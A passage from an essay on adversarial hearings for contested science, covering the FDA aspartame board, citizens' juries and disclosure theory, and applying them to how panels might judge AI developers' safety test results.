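Some of his advisers disagreed with him. The news agency UPI's investigation, *NutraSweet* (1987), found that three statisticians on his six-member review team did not think Searle had proved with reasonable certainty that aspartame was safe. One of them, Satya Dubey, had called the tumour data "worrisome" in an internal memo. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* also mentions three doubters on the team, but GAO found no evidence that anyone had pressured the commissioner. Of 69 scientists who answered a GAO questionnaire, 12 had major concerns about aspartame's safety.

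Later research has not settled, to everyone's satisfaction, whether the board or the commissioner was right. In July 2023 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", and on the same day the FDA repeated that it is safe (Ellman, Lehmann and colleagues, 2024, *The Curious Case of Aspartame*). The board had not claimed that aspartame causes tumours. By law Searle had to establish a reasonable certainty of no harm, and the board and the commissioner disagreed about whether it had done so. Their disagreement was partly about the evidence from rats and partly about how much doubt a regulator should tolerate.

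The questioning also left a basic factual error uncorrected, despite three days of expert argument. A witness for Searle testified that a four-ounce hamburger contains 4,000 milligrams of phenylalanine, and the board used this figure as a benchmark for the amount in aspartame. The commissioner looked up the composition of cooked hamburger and found the amount was about 1,150 milligrams. He said, reasonably, that the correction did not change the board's conclusions. Still, the wrong figure made the sweetener look safer by comparison, and it reached the written decision although anyone with a reference table could have caught it.

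### Was the board a science court?

Some commentators called the aspartame board a science court. Others thought it resembled a scientific seminar, because nobody argued for a policy. The FDA also asked the board whether to allow aspartame in food, which went further than Kantrowitz wanted. Jasanoff describes the board's findings as only advisory, which slightly understates their legal force. According to ACUS, a board's ruling has the same legal status as an administrative law judge's initial decision, so the commissioner had to formally reverse the board's ruling to approve aspartame.

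Jasanoff thinks the board did well at bringing scientific disagreements into the open and badly at guiding policy. Critics suspected the board's members of disciplinary and institutional bias, and lawyers complained that its decision did not cite the record. She prefers a more negotiated process, such as the FDA's review of sulphites, chemicals that keep food from discolouring but had caused severe and sometimes fatal allergic reactions. An expert panel first thought warning labels would be enough. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and scientists, it recommended banning sulphites in some foods, especially fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA followed the advice and met no serious opposition.

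Jasanoff judges success mainly by whether people accept the result. Acceptance matters to a regulator, but experts can also negotiate a wrong answer that nobody opposes. Another of her cases shows why accuracy is hard to judge even afterwards. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to withdraw Alar, a chemical that apple growers used, because animal studies suggested that it caused cancer. A panel of outside scientists, which she likens to judges, rejected the studies as flawed. The agency then asked the manufacturer for more tests, and these apparently confirmed the danger. The panel may have been right that the first studies were flawed and still have delayed the right decision.

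The FDA's second board, on the contraceptive Depo-Provera, also found the evidence from the manufacturer, Upjohn, insufficient. It held its hearing in 1983 and advised against approval in October 1984. Multinational Monitor's *The Case Against Depo-Provera* (1985), an article hostile to the drug, quotes the board as calling most of the Upjohn-sponsored studies "uncoordinated" and "haphazard". Two boards are too few to establish that the procedure makes decisions more accurate, but they show that scientists from outside an agency can examine a company's own research and judge it inadequate.

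Cost was a common complaint about both boards. A study for ACUS attributed much of the expense and delay to management problems that the FDA could fix, for example by appointing the chair at the start and giving members more staff. ACUS recommended further experiments and named four regulators that might try something similar, including the Environmental Protection Agency.

### Hearings at universities

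Kantrowitz kept testing the idea at universities, running a few hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth in the years before 1993. One subject was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemical waste had leaked from a dump. Another was whether the "Star Wars" missile defence system could work. Jurs also mentions a 1991 University of Washington review of bovine growth hormone that used a science court.

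Kantrowitz's hearings were run like college seminars with a few added rules, mainly that nobody could argue about policy. Participants could ask whether the leaked chemicals had made people in the area ill, but not what the government should do for the residents. Mazur thought that these hearings, together with his own exchange in Syracuse, had disposed of the old objection that facts can't be separated from values. He wrote that separating them had never caused a serious problem in practice.

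The hearings were easier than a real case, which limits this conclusion. No official was waiting to act on the findings, so participants lost little by keeping to the rules. Mazur says most of the audience apparently found the hearings educational, but he reports no measurement of what they learned or whether they became better at telling which expert was right.

The trials did change Mazur's mind about judges. Once the experts had compared their positions, only a few factual disagreements were left, and in every trial too little was known to resolve them, usually because nobody had suitable data. Judges would have had to report that nobody could answer the question yet. So Mazur proposed replacing the judges with a referee who would help the two sides write down where they agreed and disagreed. This would also please critics who feared a supreme court of science.

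The aspartame case shows what would be lost if a science court only listed agreed and disputed facts. Much as Mazur predicted, the board found that the available data could not settle the question of tumours. Because Searle had to prove safety, this finding kept its product off the market until the commissioner intervened. A list of facts could not have done this, because someone still had to decide whether the remaining doubt was small enough to approve the product.

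### Why the winning side stays away

Mazur's last lesson was that whenever people used something like a science court, one side wanted to take part and the organisers had to prod the other into cooperating. The eager side was always losing the policy fight. The other side seems to have judged that a hearing could not help it and might hurt it. Mazur concluded that by the time technical disputes reach public policy, they are mainly political and only secondarily, if at all, about science.

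He found a parallel in patent law. Phillip Sperber had asked why the owner of a doubtful patent would go to an expert arbitrator, who would know exactly how weak it was, when a judge without technical experience would be a better gamble. By the same reasoning, a party with a weak scientific case may prefer lay deciders to scientist judges if nobody on the other side can explain the weakness to laypeople.

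When a hearing is voluntary, the party that benefits from the present situation can prevent it by refusing to take part, and its claims will often be the ones that most need examination. If it does take part, it can bargain over the terms, for instance by asking for a narrow question or withholding some records. The organisers may accept because the alternative is no hearing. A company that is free to release an AI model without a hearing would have the same advantage over critics who want one.

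A party's refusal to take part is, by itself, weak evidence for a lay decider. A company with a dangerous product has a reason to stay away, but so does a company that already has permission to sell a safe one, because the best result it can expect is to keep that permission. The hearings that do take place will also over-represent disputes in which neither side felt sure of winning, so even if they went well, that would be poor evidence of how a reluctant and powerful party would behave in one.

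This problem did not arise with aspartame because Searle could not stay away. The objectors already had a right to a formal hearing, so the company would face questioning either way, and after December 1975 it had no approval to protect and wanted a ruling. Nobody in Minnesota arranged anything comparable, and the mediator could only use persuasion. When ACUS recommended that other agencies try boards like the FDA's, it called them "a voluntary alternative to a hearing that would otherwise be held". Under that arrangement, a company may choose between a panel of scientists and a judge, but it has to answer its critics before one of them.

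## Citizens' juries with witnesses and cross-examination, 1971 to the 2020s

A science court needed both sides to attend, and the side that was winning usually preferred to stay away. A citizens' jury is easier to arrange because the organisers recruit the panel and can replace a witness who declines. Jurors also hear the experts directly and then recommend a policy, whereas Kantrowitz wanted scientists to establish the facts and hand them to lay deciders.

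### Crosby's design

The political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center, which he founded in 1974 to refine the method, he wanted to increase reason and empathy among citizens discussing a policy or evaluating candidates for office. According to Participedia, an online encyclopaedia of public participation, the first jury, on health care, was held in 1974, and Peter Dienel introduced the model in Germany in the same decade.

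The Jefferson Center recruits people at random and selects among them so that the jury resembles the community in age, education, race, place of residence and political affiliation. Its *Components of a citizens jury* recommends 15 to 24 jurors, which is enough for a range of views but few enough for quiet people to be heard. Some of the Center's juries had only 12. Juries usually sit for three to six days, and the Center pays jurors a stipend so that people who cannot afford to give up the time can take part.

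Some witnesses are background experts who explain the subject, and others argue for a position. All must leave ample time for the jurors' questions and answer briefly and directly. A moderator stops any one juror from dominating, and the jurors say each day whether they think the staff are being fair. On the last day, the jurors write their recommendations in their own words.

Crosby's format has no case managers and no exchange of factual statements before the hearing. Two witnesses may therefore spend much of a session on a difference in wording that a referee could have resolved beforehand, as Mazur did by letter in the Syracuse dispute.

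The Center also used juries to examine candidates' positions, first in the presidential election of 1976 and later in races in Minnesota and Pennsylvania. It stopped doing this after the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, ruled in 1993 that it was inappropriate for a non-profit. The Center ran 22 juries in the 1990s, but by 2002 few officials had taken much notice of them. The format spread more widely in Britain and Australia, often with changes.

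Accounts differ on how binding a jury's recommendation is. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Public Participation Guide* says that in most cases the responsible agency agrees in advance to carry out the jury's decision. Participedia describes most juries as advisory, with the authority promising to respond. Participedia's description fits the juries below better.

### Who questions the witnesses

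In most citizens' juries, the jurors cross-examine the witnesses, as the opposing lawyer would in a courtroom. The EPA guide uses the word "cross-examined" for the jurors' questions. *Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) compared ten projects on energy and the environment, mostly citizens' juries. Typically each witness spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and then took questions from the jurors. One project, a British climate summit in 2007, had no opposing argument.

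The organisers can still build opposition into a jury by inviting witnesses for each side. They can also hand part of that choice to the parties or to the jurors. Four of the juries that Roberts and colleagues compared show the range:

| Jury | Jurors | Days | Witnesses | Who chose the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish wind farms, 2013–14 | 47, in three juries | 2 | 5 per jury | A board of organisations with different views |
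| Genetically engineered crops, Oregon, 2014 | 20 | 4 | 5 | The campaign in favour, and the organisers for the side against |
| Nuclear waste, South Australia, first jury, 2016 | 50 | 4 | 23 | The jurors, from a list of 85 |
| Nuclear waste, South Australia, second jury, 2016 | 350 | 5.5 | 31 | The jurors, from a list of 200 |

The Oregon jury was a Citizens' Initiative Review, an adaptation of Crosby's format that informs voters before they decide on a ballot measure. The measure was a proposed ban on growing some genetically engineered plants in one county. The witnesses were openly called advocates, and supporters of the ban appeared in their official campaign role. All the advocates answered questions as a panel, so each heard what the others told the jurors and could respond.

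But the two sides did not start on equal terms, because a campaign knows who argues its case best, while organisers looking for opponents have to guess. Kantrowitz's task force had a better method in theory, since groups would compete to represent each side. That works only if both sides have organised groups that want to compete.

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that designs and runs citizens' juries, has small groups of jurors question experts. *Hearing from Experts*, by Lyn Carson, the foundation's research director, describes 42 jurors sitting in seven circles of six, with an empty chair in each circle. Six experts take six of the chairs, and the seventh group uses the time to discuss its questions. After 10 to 15 minutes, the experts move to the next circle. They may not give speeches, and Carson says the questions often exhaust them.

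Each juror has far more chance to ask questions in these circles than in a full session, but the experts no longer face each other. If an expert makes a doubtful claim in one circle, no rival is there to contradict it, and the next group may not ask about it. Jurors can post unresolved questions on boards for later answers, but this helps only if they noticed the problem.

Denmark's consensus conference has no opposing sides. The Danish Board of Technology, which the country's parliament set up to assess new technologies, held the first one in 1987, on gene technology. A panel of about 14 laypeople spends two weekends learning about the subject and writing its own questions. Experts answer the questions at a public conference lasting several days, and the panel questions them further. The panel then writes a report, aiming for agreement. The experts may correct factual errors before the report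 is final, but they may not change the panel's conclusions.

Experts at such a conference don't have the job of defeating one another, so they have less reason to exaggerate. The correction stage could also have caught the wrong hamburger figure in the aspartame board's decision. But experts who are there only to answer questions have little reason to look for what another expert left out. If a company omitted an unfavourable test from its report, someone would have to suspect the omission before the panel could ask about it.

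### The Scottish wind-farm juries

Researchers in Scotland asked each of three juries to agree on principles for deciding about wind farms and to explain them (Roberts and Escobar, 2015, *Involving communities in deliberation*). They chose three places with different experience of wind farms. Aberfeldy had one nearby, Helensburgh had a proposal for one, and Coldstream had neither. The organisers did not reveal the topic while recruiting, so that people would not join because of their opinions on it.

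On the first day, each jury heard an introductory witness, whom the organisers had cast as neutral and asked to explain the context as a teacher would. It then heard two witnesses for wind power or wind farms and two against, whom the organisers had asked to argue from their own positions. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, followed by about 20 minutes of questions. The jurors went home with a handbook and received written answers to their remaining questions. Two or three weeks later they met again without the witnesses and wrote their principles.

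Roberts and colleagues later interviewed all seven witnesses. At least three had seen their job as educating the jurors, although the organisers had cast most of the witnesses as advocates. Several had not expected the experience to be so demanding and adversarial. All seven disliked the format of arguments for and against, mostly because they thought the issue of wind farms had more than two sides.

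Jurors found the supposedly neutral witness helpful, but they and other witnesses doubted his neutrality, and one complaint was that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that the expert witnesses underrated the jurors, who could question him themselves. The complaint still has some merit, because each advocate shared a session with an opponent, while the neutral witness spoke alone and first, when the jurors knew least. If a developer's engineer gave the background briefing on an AI model, she would have the same advantage, even if she were honest.

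Each witness also thought his own evidence was sound and his opponents' misleading. Roberts and colleagues confirm that some witnesses made unsupported claims or presented poor evidence. Nobody had checked the material in advance. The organisers had asked for slides beforehand, but no witness sent any.

The 2015 report on the project recommended that the board of organisations check the quality of evidence before a hearing. Roberts and colleagues were warier of interfering with what witnesses say, and preferred to put recordings or transcripts online so that outside experts could criticise them. This would be workable in the two or three weeks between the jury's meetings if a specialist on the other side had time to watch and the organisers passed the criticism on to the jurors.

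The questioning was also uneven. Jurors generally asked for facts and clarification, and their questions did not simply follow their emotional reactions. But recruitment problems left one jury with few members who initially favoured wind farms. That jury scrutinised the two sides unequally, heard few counter-arguments in its own discussion and became more strongly opposed. The two more diverse juries moved from a largely positive view of wind energy's impact to a moderately positive one.

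With only three juries, the researchers could not separate the effect of diversity from other differences between the towns. Still, the result suggests a weakness in relying on jurors to cross-examine. People tend to question a witness more closely when they already disagree with that witness, so a panel that leans one way will leave some claims unchallenged. An opposing advocate has a reason to challenge the claims the panel likes.

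The researchers' closest measure of accuracy was a set of questionnaires given at the start and end of each day. Jurors learned about climate change and energy on the day they heard witnesses and in the weeks before the second meeting. They learned nothing more while deliberating, and some passed on incorrect information. They were more likely to recall something correctly if they had looked it up themselves. Two organisers attended the second day as information officers, to correct misunderstandings from the handbook and the testimony and sometimes to challenge agreement that came too easily. Roberts and colleagues thought the officers were useful but warned that the role could influence the outcome.

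A better questionnaire score shows that jurors have learned facts, but not that they can tell which of two experts is right when the facts are in dispute. The jurors found competing evidence hard to make sense of, and many of the principles they wrote were about the kind of evidence decision-makers should use.

Most other figures from citizens' juries measure satisfaction. In Scotland, 84 per cent of jurors said the principles reflected their views to a large extent. Knobloch and Gastil's *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* used participants' own ratings, from 15 of the Oregon-style reviews, of their satisfaction, how much they had learned and whether they had changed their minds. A jury could do well on all these measures and still reach a false conclusion about the science.

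### When jurors change their minds

The power of whoever selects the witnesses depends partly on when jurors form their views. A good discussion might make up for a poor choice of witnesses if jurors mostly change their minds while talking to each other, but probably not if they change them earlier.

A citizens' jury in Far North Queensland considered the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through rainforest between Cape Tribulation and the Bloomfield River. Niemeyer (2005), in *Deliberation in the Wilderness*, reports that 12 randomly selected citizens spent four days on the question. They visited the road, questioned technical witnesses and community representatives, and wrote a report.

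Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They think theorists of deliberation pay too much attention to talk, and that much of deliberation happens when a person reflects privately on what she has heard, which they call "deliberation within". Jurors in the Scottish study moved in both directions after each phase, but the information phase also had the strongest effect there.

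The comparison does not cleanly separate the effects of information and discussion. The information phase came first, when the jurors had the most to learn, so a smaller change during the discussion is unsurprising. In Queensland, that phase also included the visit to the road, and seeing a place may affect people differently from hearing a witness describe it. The jurors also knew that they would discuss the issue later. Roberts and Escobar found that expecting to justify their views to the others gave jurors a strong incentive to inform themselves. Without a planned discussion, the information might have had less effect. Separating the two effects would require a second group that received the same information but never expected to discuss it.

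Even so, both studies suggest that organisers should not count on discussion to make up for a one-sided list of witnesses. Jurors can question arguments they have heard and draw on their own experience, but they are unlikely to come up with a technical objection that no witness raised. Roberts and colleagues conclude that a jury's validity depends heavily on how organisers choose witnesses and present evidence.

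### Letting the jurors choose

Roberts and colleagues rank five ways of choosing witnesses. The least desirable is to let the body that commissioned the jury choose them, and an oversight panel is somewhat better. It is better still for the jurors to decide how the selection should work, or to choose from a list of candidates. The most desirable is for the jurors to name the witnesses themselves.

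The newDemocracy Foundation follows the upper part of this ranking. Carson writes that it insists on letting participants choose their experts after absorbing some introductory information. That information comes from the decision-maker and from speakers nominated by others, so the commissioning body still helps determine what participants learn before they choose.

There is a practical reason for this. People new to a subject may not know what to ask or who could answer. They may also choose witnesses who agree with them. An introduction helps with the first problem but does little about the second, and it may add its own bias if the decision-maker favours one outcome.

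The largest trial of the rule took place in South Australia in 2016. The state government asked under what circumstances, if any, the state could store nuclear waste from other countries. The first jury, of 50 people, set the agenda for a public consultation and picked its witnesses from people who had made submissions to an official inquiry on nuclear power. All 50 then joined the second jury of 350. A reference group of interested organisations proposed 160 candidate witnesses for the second jury, and the jurors added 40 more.

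About two-thirds of the second jury completely rejected storing foreign waste. The other third wrote a minority report asking for the discussion to continue. InDaily's *Inside the chaos and bias of the citizens jury* (2016) is a hostile account by an expert witness who had supported citizens' juries for years. After spending a day with the jurors and talking to some of them afterwards, the witness described the process as chaotic and rushed.

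This is one person's opinion, and partly second-hand, so it can't establish that the jury was biased or that a calmer one would have voted differently. But it shows that letting jurors choose the witnesses did not protect the result from accusations of bias. The reference group had also supplied four-fifths of the names. Someone could influence such a jury a lot by shaping the list, even if the jurors chose every witness from it.

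Jurors can also hear only the witnesses who agree to come. The Scottish organisers approached 25 candidates to get seven witnesses, and had to take one from their own board. Two-thirds of the candidates declined because of other commitments. A Canadian project approached 34 people to get seven. None of the projects that Roberts and colleagues compared paid witnesses more than their expenses.

Unpaid work of this kind is easier for people whose employers have an interest in the result. All the Scottish witnesses in favour of wind farms worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body. One witness thought it unfair to set industry, with its polished presentations, against voluntary groups. A jury on an AI model would have the same problem, since the developer could send well-prepared staff, while its critics might have to take a day off work. Paying witnesses would reduce this imbalance,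 although five of the seven in Scotland thought payment was unnecessary or would compromise them.

Organisers do not usually publish enough for outsiders to judge their choice of experts. Roberts (2022), in *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics*, found no detailed and transparent account of how organisers identify and select experts or the people who oversee the experts' contributions. A list of everyone they approached, with the reasons for refusals, would let an outsider see whether one side was missing. It would not make that side take part, because a citizens' jury has no formal power to summon a reluctant witness or make a company produce its records.

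### Pamuk's science court with citizens

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada thought citizens' juries were better suited to questions of value than to technical ones, according to Participedia's summary of their review. Kantrowitz separated the two kinds of question in a similar way. Pamuk drops this separation in her own science court, where opposing scientists question each other before randomly chosen citizens.

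In her interview with Undark, she gives the example of a government that has to choose between a strict lockdown and a looser policy in a pandemic. In her plan, the scientists' questions would bring out the evidence and uncertainty behind each policy, and the citizens would then choose according to their own political beliefs. The least diverse Scottish jury spared the side it leaned towards from questions. A panel in her plan couldn't do this, because the scientists would do the cross-examining.

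Pamuk argues that people can't debate the science separately from the policy it will serve. In the lockdown example, participants in a purely factual hearing might ask how many infections each policy would prevent. That question leaves out lost schooling and loneliness, so whoever chose it has made a judgement about which harms matter. Deciding how much evidence to demand before acting involves the same kind of judgement. Someone who fears the disease most will accept weaker evidence for a lockdown than someone who mainly fears the lockdown's side effects, even though both may be reading the data correctly.

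She also thinks such choices begin long before any hearing. Scientists and their funders decide what to study, and those decisions shape the later public debate. A panel given only the established facts cannot tell which facts nobody tried to establish. Choosing which tests to run on an AI model is a decision of this kind.

Mazur's experience counts somewhat against Pamuk's argument, because he found that scientists at his and Kantrowitz's trial hearings could keep to the facts without serious trouble. Combining the two questions also makes votes hard to interpret. If a panel votes for the looser policy, an official cannot tell whether the citizens doubted that a lockdown would work or thought it too burdensome. When new data arrive, only the citizens who doubted the lockdown's effect would have a reason to change their votes. Before the vote, the court could ask citizens to record which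 factual claims they accepted. This would keep the policy context that Pamuk wants and give researchers a record they could later check for accuracy.

Pamuk's court would also limit citizens to two policies, which is another difficulty. The Scottish witnesses thought two sides were too few for a debate about wind farms. In South Australia, the minority on the second jury neither approved the storage of foreign waste nor ruled it out, so a yes-or-no choice would have misrepresented their view. Whoever writes the two options for Pamuk's court would have at least as much power as the person who picks the witnesses in an ordinary jury. A government could steer the result by pairing its preferred policy with an extreme one, even if the citizens chose freely between them.

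Pamuk concedes that citizens who can't tell a virus from a bacterium aren't equipped to judge a strategy against infectious disease. Her court needs the public to understand science better, which is a lot to require, since public education changes slowly and a government in a pandemic has to decide within weeks.

Some juries try to provide a little of this education themselves. The newDemocracy Foundation trains its jurors in critical thinking, and the Oregon reviews begin with an exercise in weighing competing arguments. Roberts and Escobar wanted a whole day of induction. A day's training might teach jurors to ask how an expert knows something and what would change the expert's mind, but they would still depend on the opposing scientist to tell them whether a biology test is hard enough to reveal a dangerous skill.

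Pamuk responded to the fear that visible disagreement lowers trust by arguing that the audience also sees how far the disagreement extends. Roberts and colleagues cite an observation by the political scientist James Fishkin that also counts against this fear. When participants in his deliberative polls learn that the experts disagree, they feel freer to examine the issue for themselves. But the observation does not show whether they then examine the evidence more carefully or simply dismiss it.

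After several days, jurors know which points both sides accept, but a member of the public who reads a headline about the hearing learns only that the scientists disagreed. Pamuk's reply therefore works better if the court publishes the agreed facts prominently, as Kantrowitz's task force intended to do.

Pamuk's concern about trust extends to decisions that officials and scientists make out of sight. The Obama administration imposed a moratorium on research with lethal pathogens, and the government lifted it three years later. She says it is very difficult to find any record of the reasoning, or to learn whether anyone had concluded that the research was now safe. With a public hearing, people who disagreed with the decision would have known which argument to answer, even if the decision had been no better.

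## Theory and courtroom experiments on opposing experts, 1970s to 2010s

No one ever fully tested a science court, and researchers who studied citizens' juries mostly measured learning and satisfaction. The better evidence on accuracy comes from economists, who have worked out what competing parties would reveal under stated assumptions, and from psychologists, who have staged trials knowing which expert had the better research.

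### What an interested party reveals

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as many people assume it does. In their model, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) describe it in *Sequential Advocacy*, a party can conceal what it knows but cannot falsify it.

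Under that assumption, a decider may not need competition. Suppose a company knows its product's safety score, from 1 to 10, and can either prove the score or say nothing. A company with a 10 will prove it. Buyers then know that a silent company has at most a 9, so a company with a 9 will also prove its score to avoid being taken for something worse. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only a company with a 1 has nothing to gain by speaking. Buyers can therefore learn almost as much from a company's silence as from a published score.

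This works only if the decider knows that the score exists and that the company wants it to look high, and assumes the worst when the company is silent. Milgrom and Roberts call such a decider strategically sophisticated and well informed. Beniers and colleagues describe an unsophisticated decider as one who learns only what someone tells her.

Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough for a decider who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. But it can reduce or even eliminate her need for prior knowledge and suspicion if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

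The condition about opposed interests requires that every important fact have someone who gains by revealing it. Even fierce competitors can fail to meet this condition, because both may want to hide the same fact. If the organisers of a hearing invited a rival AI company to argue against a release, the rival would gladly expose faults that only the other company's model had, but it would have much less reason to mention a fault that both companies' models shared.

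### Ten tests, three failures

A small example shows how much depends on what the panel and the opponent know. A developer runs ten equally important safety tests on a model, which passes seven and fails three. The developer shows the panel only the seven passes, all of them genuine.

| Situation | What the panel hears | Failures it infers |
|---|---|---|
| A trusting panel | Seven passes | None |
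| A sceptical panel that knows the developer ran ten tests | Seven passes | Three |
| A sceptical panel that does not know the number | Seven passes | Somewhere between none and a great many |
| A trusting panel, with an opponent who holds the records | Seven passes and three failures | Three |
| A trusting panel, with an opponent who does not hold the records | Seven passes and a warning that there may be other tests | Depends on what she can find out |

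The sceptical panel that knows how many tests were run can work out the number of failures without an opponent. It infers that the three missing results are failures, because the developer would have shown them if they were passes. Hiding them therefore gains the developer nothing. But the panel still does not know which tests the model failed, and three failures on minor reliability tests would matter less than one failure on a test of whether the model helps someone make a weapon.

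A panel that does not know how many tests were run can be just as suspicious and still get the wrong answer. Suppose it thinks the developer was equally likely to have run seven tests or ten, and that beforehand it considered every possible number of passes equally likely. The chance of exactly seven passes is then 1 in 8 with seven tests and 1 in 11 with ten. The odds are therefore 11 to 8 that the developer ran only seven, and the panel should expect about 1.3 hidden failures. That estimate is too low for this developer, which hid three, and too high for one that ran seven tests, passed them all and cannot prove that there were no others.

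The economist Emeric Henry studies the honest developer's problem in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*. When outsiders cannot see how much research a biased party has done, the party has to do more than it otherwise would, and in equilibrium it discloses all of it. This leaves the party worse off, but the extra research can benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure may sometimes do harm. Henry also identifies cases in which the party withholds evidence, which make a disclosure rule more attractive.

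These theories depend on deciders correctly discounting selected evidence, which people may not do. In the experiment reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, one participant played a researcher who could manipulate how a sample was chosen, and another an evaluator who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as game theory predicted, but the evaluators departed significantly from the predictions. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the choice of sample.

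An opponent who holds the records solves most of this. When she shows the three failures, even a panel that believes everything it hears arrives at the right total and learns which tests the model failed. To get the records, she would normally need a leak, the developer's consent or compulsory disclosure (called "discovery" in court), which forces a party to hand over records it would rather keep.

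Without the records, she can only tell the panel that the seven results may be a selection. This helps a trusting panel by making it suspicious, but the panel still doesn't know how many tests the developer ran. Her best move is to ask. If the developer's witness truthfully says ten, the panel can work out the rest without seeing more records. If the witness declines to answer, a sceptical panel will count that against the developer, who may have an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of saying what counts as a separate test.

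### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

The discussion so far has assumed that the evidence already exists and the only issue is who reveals it, but somebody also has to do the tests. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) gave a reason to hire two people with opposite briefs instead of a single neutral investigator, even though she would have no side to defend. Their argument is about incentives to search for evidence, and Beniers and colleagues set it out in a simple form.

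A decider has three options, which for an AI model in limited testing might be to release it widely, withdraw it, or keep the status quo. One possible piece of evidence favours release and another favours withdrawal, and the two are independent. If the decider sees only one, she follows it. If she sees both or neither, she keeps the status quo.

Searching for each piece of evidence takes effort. The decider cannot base a contract on that effort or on the quality of the evidence, because neither can be proved to an outsider. Anyone can see her decision, so she has to pay people according to it. Dewatripont and Tirole argue that this gives a single investigator little reason to look for both pieces. If the investigator has already found evidence for release, finding evidence against it would cancel the first discovery, and she would be paid the same as if she had found nothing.

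In a hypothetical case, each of two searches costs the investigator $10,000 and has a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence. She earns a bonus if the decision moves away from the status quo. With one search, she has a 40 per cent chance of the bonus. If she commits in advance to both, her chance rises only to 48 per cent, the chance that exactly one succeeds. The second search adds eight percentage points, so the bonus must be $125,000 to cover its $10,000 cost. She would then receive $60,000 on average for work that costs her $20,000.

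The decider could now hire one advocate for release and another for withdrawal, and pay each a bonus only if her side wins. An advocate who searches wins if she finds evidence and her opponent does not, which happens 24 per cent of the time. A bonus of about $41,700 is enough to make both search, and on average the decider pays only the cost of the two searches.

The calculation assumes that both advocates have the same chance of finding something. A critic with only public access to a model might have a 4 per cent chance instead of 40. Her bonus would then have to be ten times as large, and she would still usually find nothing, so paying critics more is a poor substitute for giving them access.

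Timing also affects how hard advocates search. In a model by Beniers and colleagues, the two advocates search over two periods. If one side finds its evidence early, the best the other can still achieve is the status quo, so it will stop searching unless that result is also rewarded. But an advocate who is paid for the status quo may collect the money without having searched. The decider can avoid this by having the advocates work in turn, so that she sees what the first has found before she sets the second's reward. The decision then takes longer or rests on less evidence.

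In a hearing on an AI model, the developer could make its case first and a critic could then investigate it. The critic would know what she had to answer, but the release would have to wait for her. Beniers and colleagues note that this order can also save money when there are only two options and the decider leans towards the status quo. If the case for change turns out to have no substance, nobody needs to pay for a search for objections.

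### When a second advocate makes silence less informative

Other theorists have found that adding an advocate can reduce the amount of evidence gathered. In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) study interest groups that investigate in private and reveal only what helps them. When one group is the only source on a question, a decider takes its silence as a sign of bad news, so the group has to investigate to avoid suspicion. If two opposed groups cover the same question, silence could mean that either is hiding something, so it harms neither very much and both have less reason to investigate.

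Suppose a panel thinks a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that a developer which investigates has an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth. If the developer is the only investigator and says nothing, the panel should lower its estimate of the chance that the model is safe from 50 per cent to about 17 per cent. Now suppose a critic also has an 80 per cent chance of learning the truth and would speak up if she found danger. If both are silent, the estimate returns to 50 per cent, because the critic's silence offsets the developer's.

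A critic without access can also mislead the panel. If the panel believes she had an 80 per cent chance of finding a problem when she had no chance, it will take her silence as reassurance and settle on 50 per cent instead of the correct 17 per cent. The panel would have judged better without a critic. A critic should therefore tell the panel at the start what she was able to examine.

This result contradicts Dewatripont and Tirole less directly than it seems to. In their model, the decider pays one advocate to look for reasons in favour and another to look for reasons against. Lefebvre and Martimort's groups have their own stake in the decision and may investigate the same question. This difference is a reason for hearing designers to make each side clearly responsible for particular questions, so that the panel knows whom to blame for a gap.

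Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosing evidence costs money, one party tends to disclose less if others disclose more, and adding parties can leave the decider worse off. When concealing or falsifying evidence costs money instead, disclosure by one party encourages disclosure by others. An opposing expert should therefore help more where hiding a test result is penalized than where submitting one is slow and expensive.

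More optimistic results depend on generous assumptions about access to evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) show that greater competition tends to increase the information revealed when the parties choose what to gather. In their model, any party can run any test, including one that closely tracks an opponent's. Outside critics of an AI company can rarely do this. The assumption that nobody falsifies evidence can also fail. Vaccari (2023) points out that a decider can rely on well-informed opponents when misreporting would bring a party prohibitive losses, but in many situations the losses are tolerable. Someone also has to check the claims. At the aspartame hearing, the amount of phenylalanine in a hamburger was easy to verify, but nobody there did so.

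The models differ on how much competition helps, but in all of them it can reveal only what some advocate knows or can obtain. If only the developer has the three failed results, even a skilled opponent cannot show them to the panel. The example also assumed that the panel would understand a failed test and weigh it correctly once an opponent had shown it. Economists usually assume this in their models, and psychologists have tried to find out whether it is true.

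### Thibaut and Walker's two answers

The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran the best-known early experiments in the 1970s. In one, they and their colleague Allan Lind gave some participants a reason to expect that a defendant was guilty before the evidence began. Participants who then heard the case from two opposing advocates relied less on that expectation than those who heard the same facts from a single neutral presenter. This is the most direct experimental support for the hope that an opponent can correct a panel's initial leaning. In one of the Scottish wind-farm juries, the panel's initial leaning had gone largely unchallenged.

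Another experiment came close to testing the argument about incentives to search. Law students acted as lawyers and could buy facts about a case. Those with a client to defend searched harder than neutral investigators when the first facts went against the client, and otherwise about as hard. The extra effort helped the side with the weaker case, so the judge received a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained. This is fair to the parties but misleads the judge if nine-tenths of the evidence points one way.

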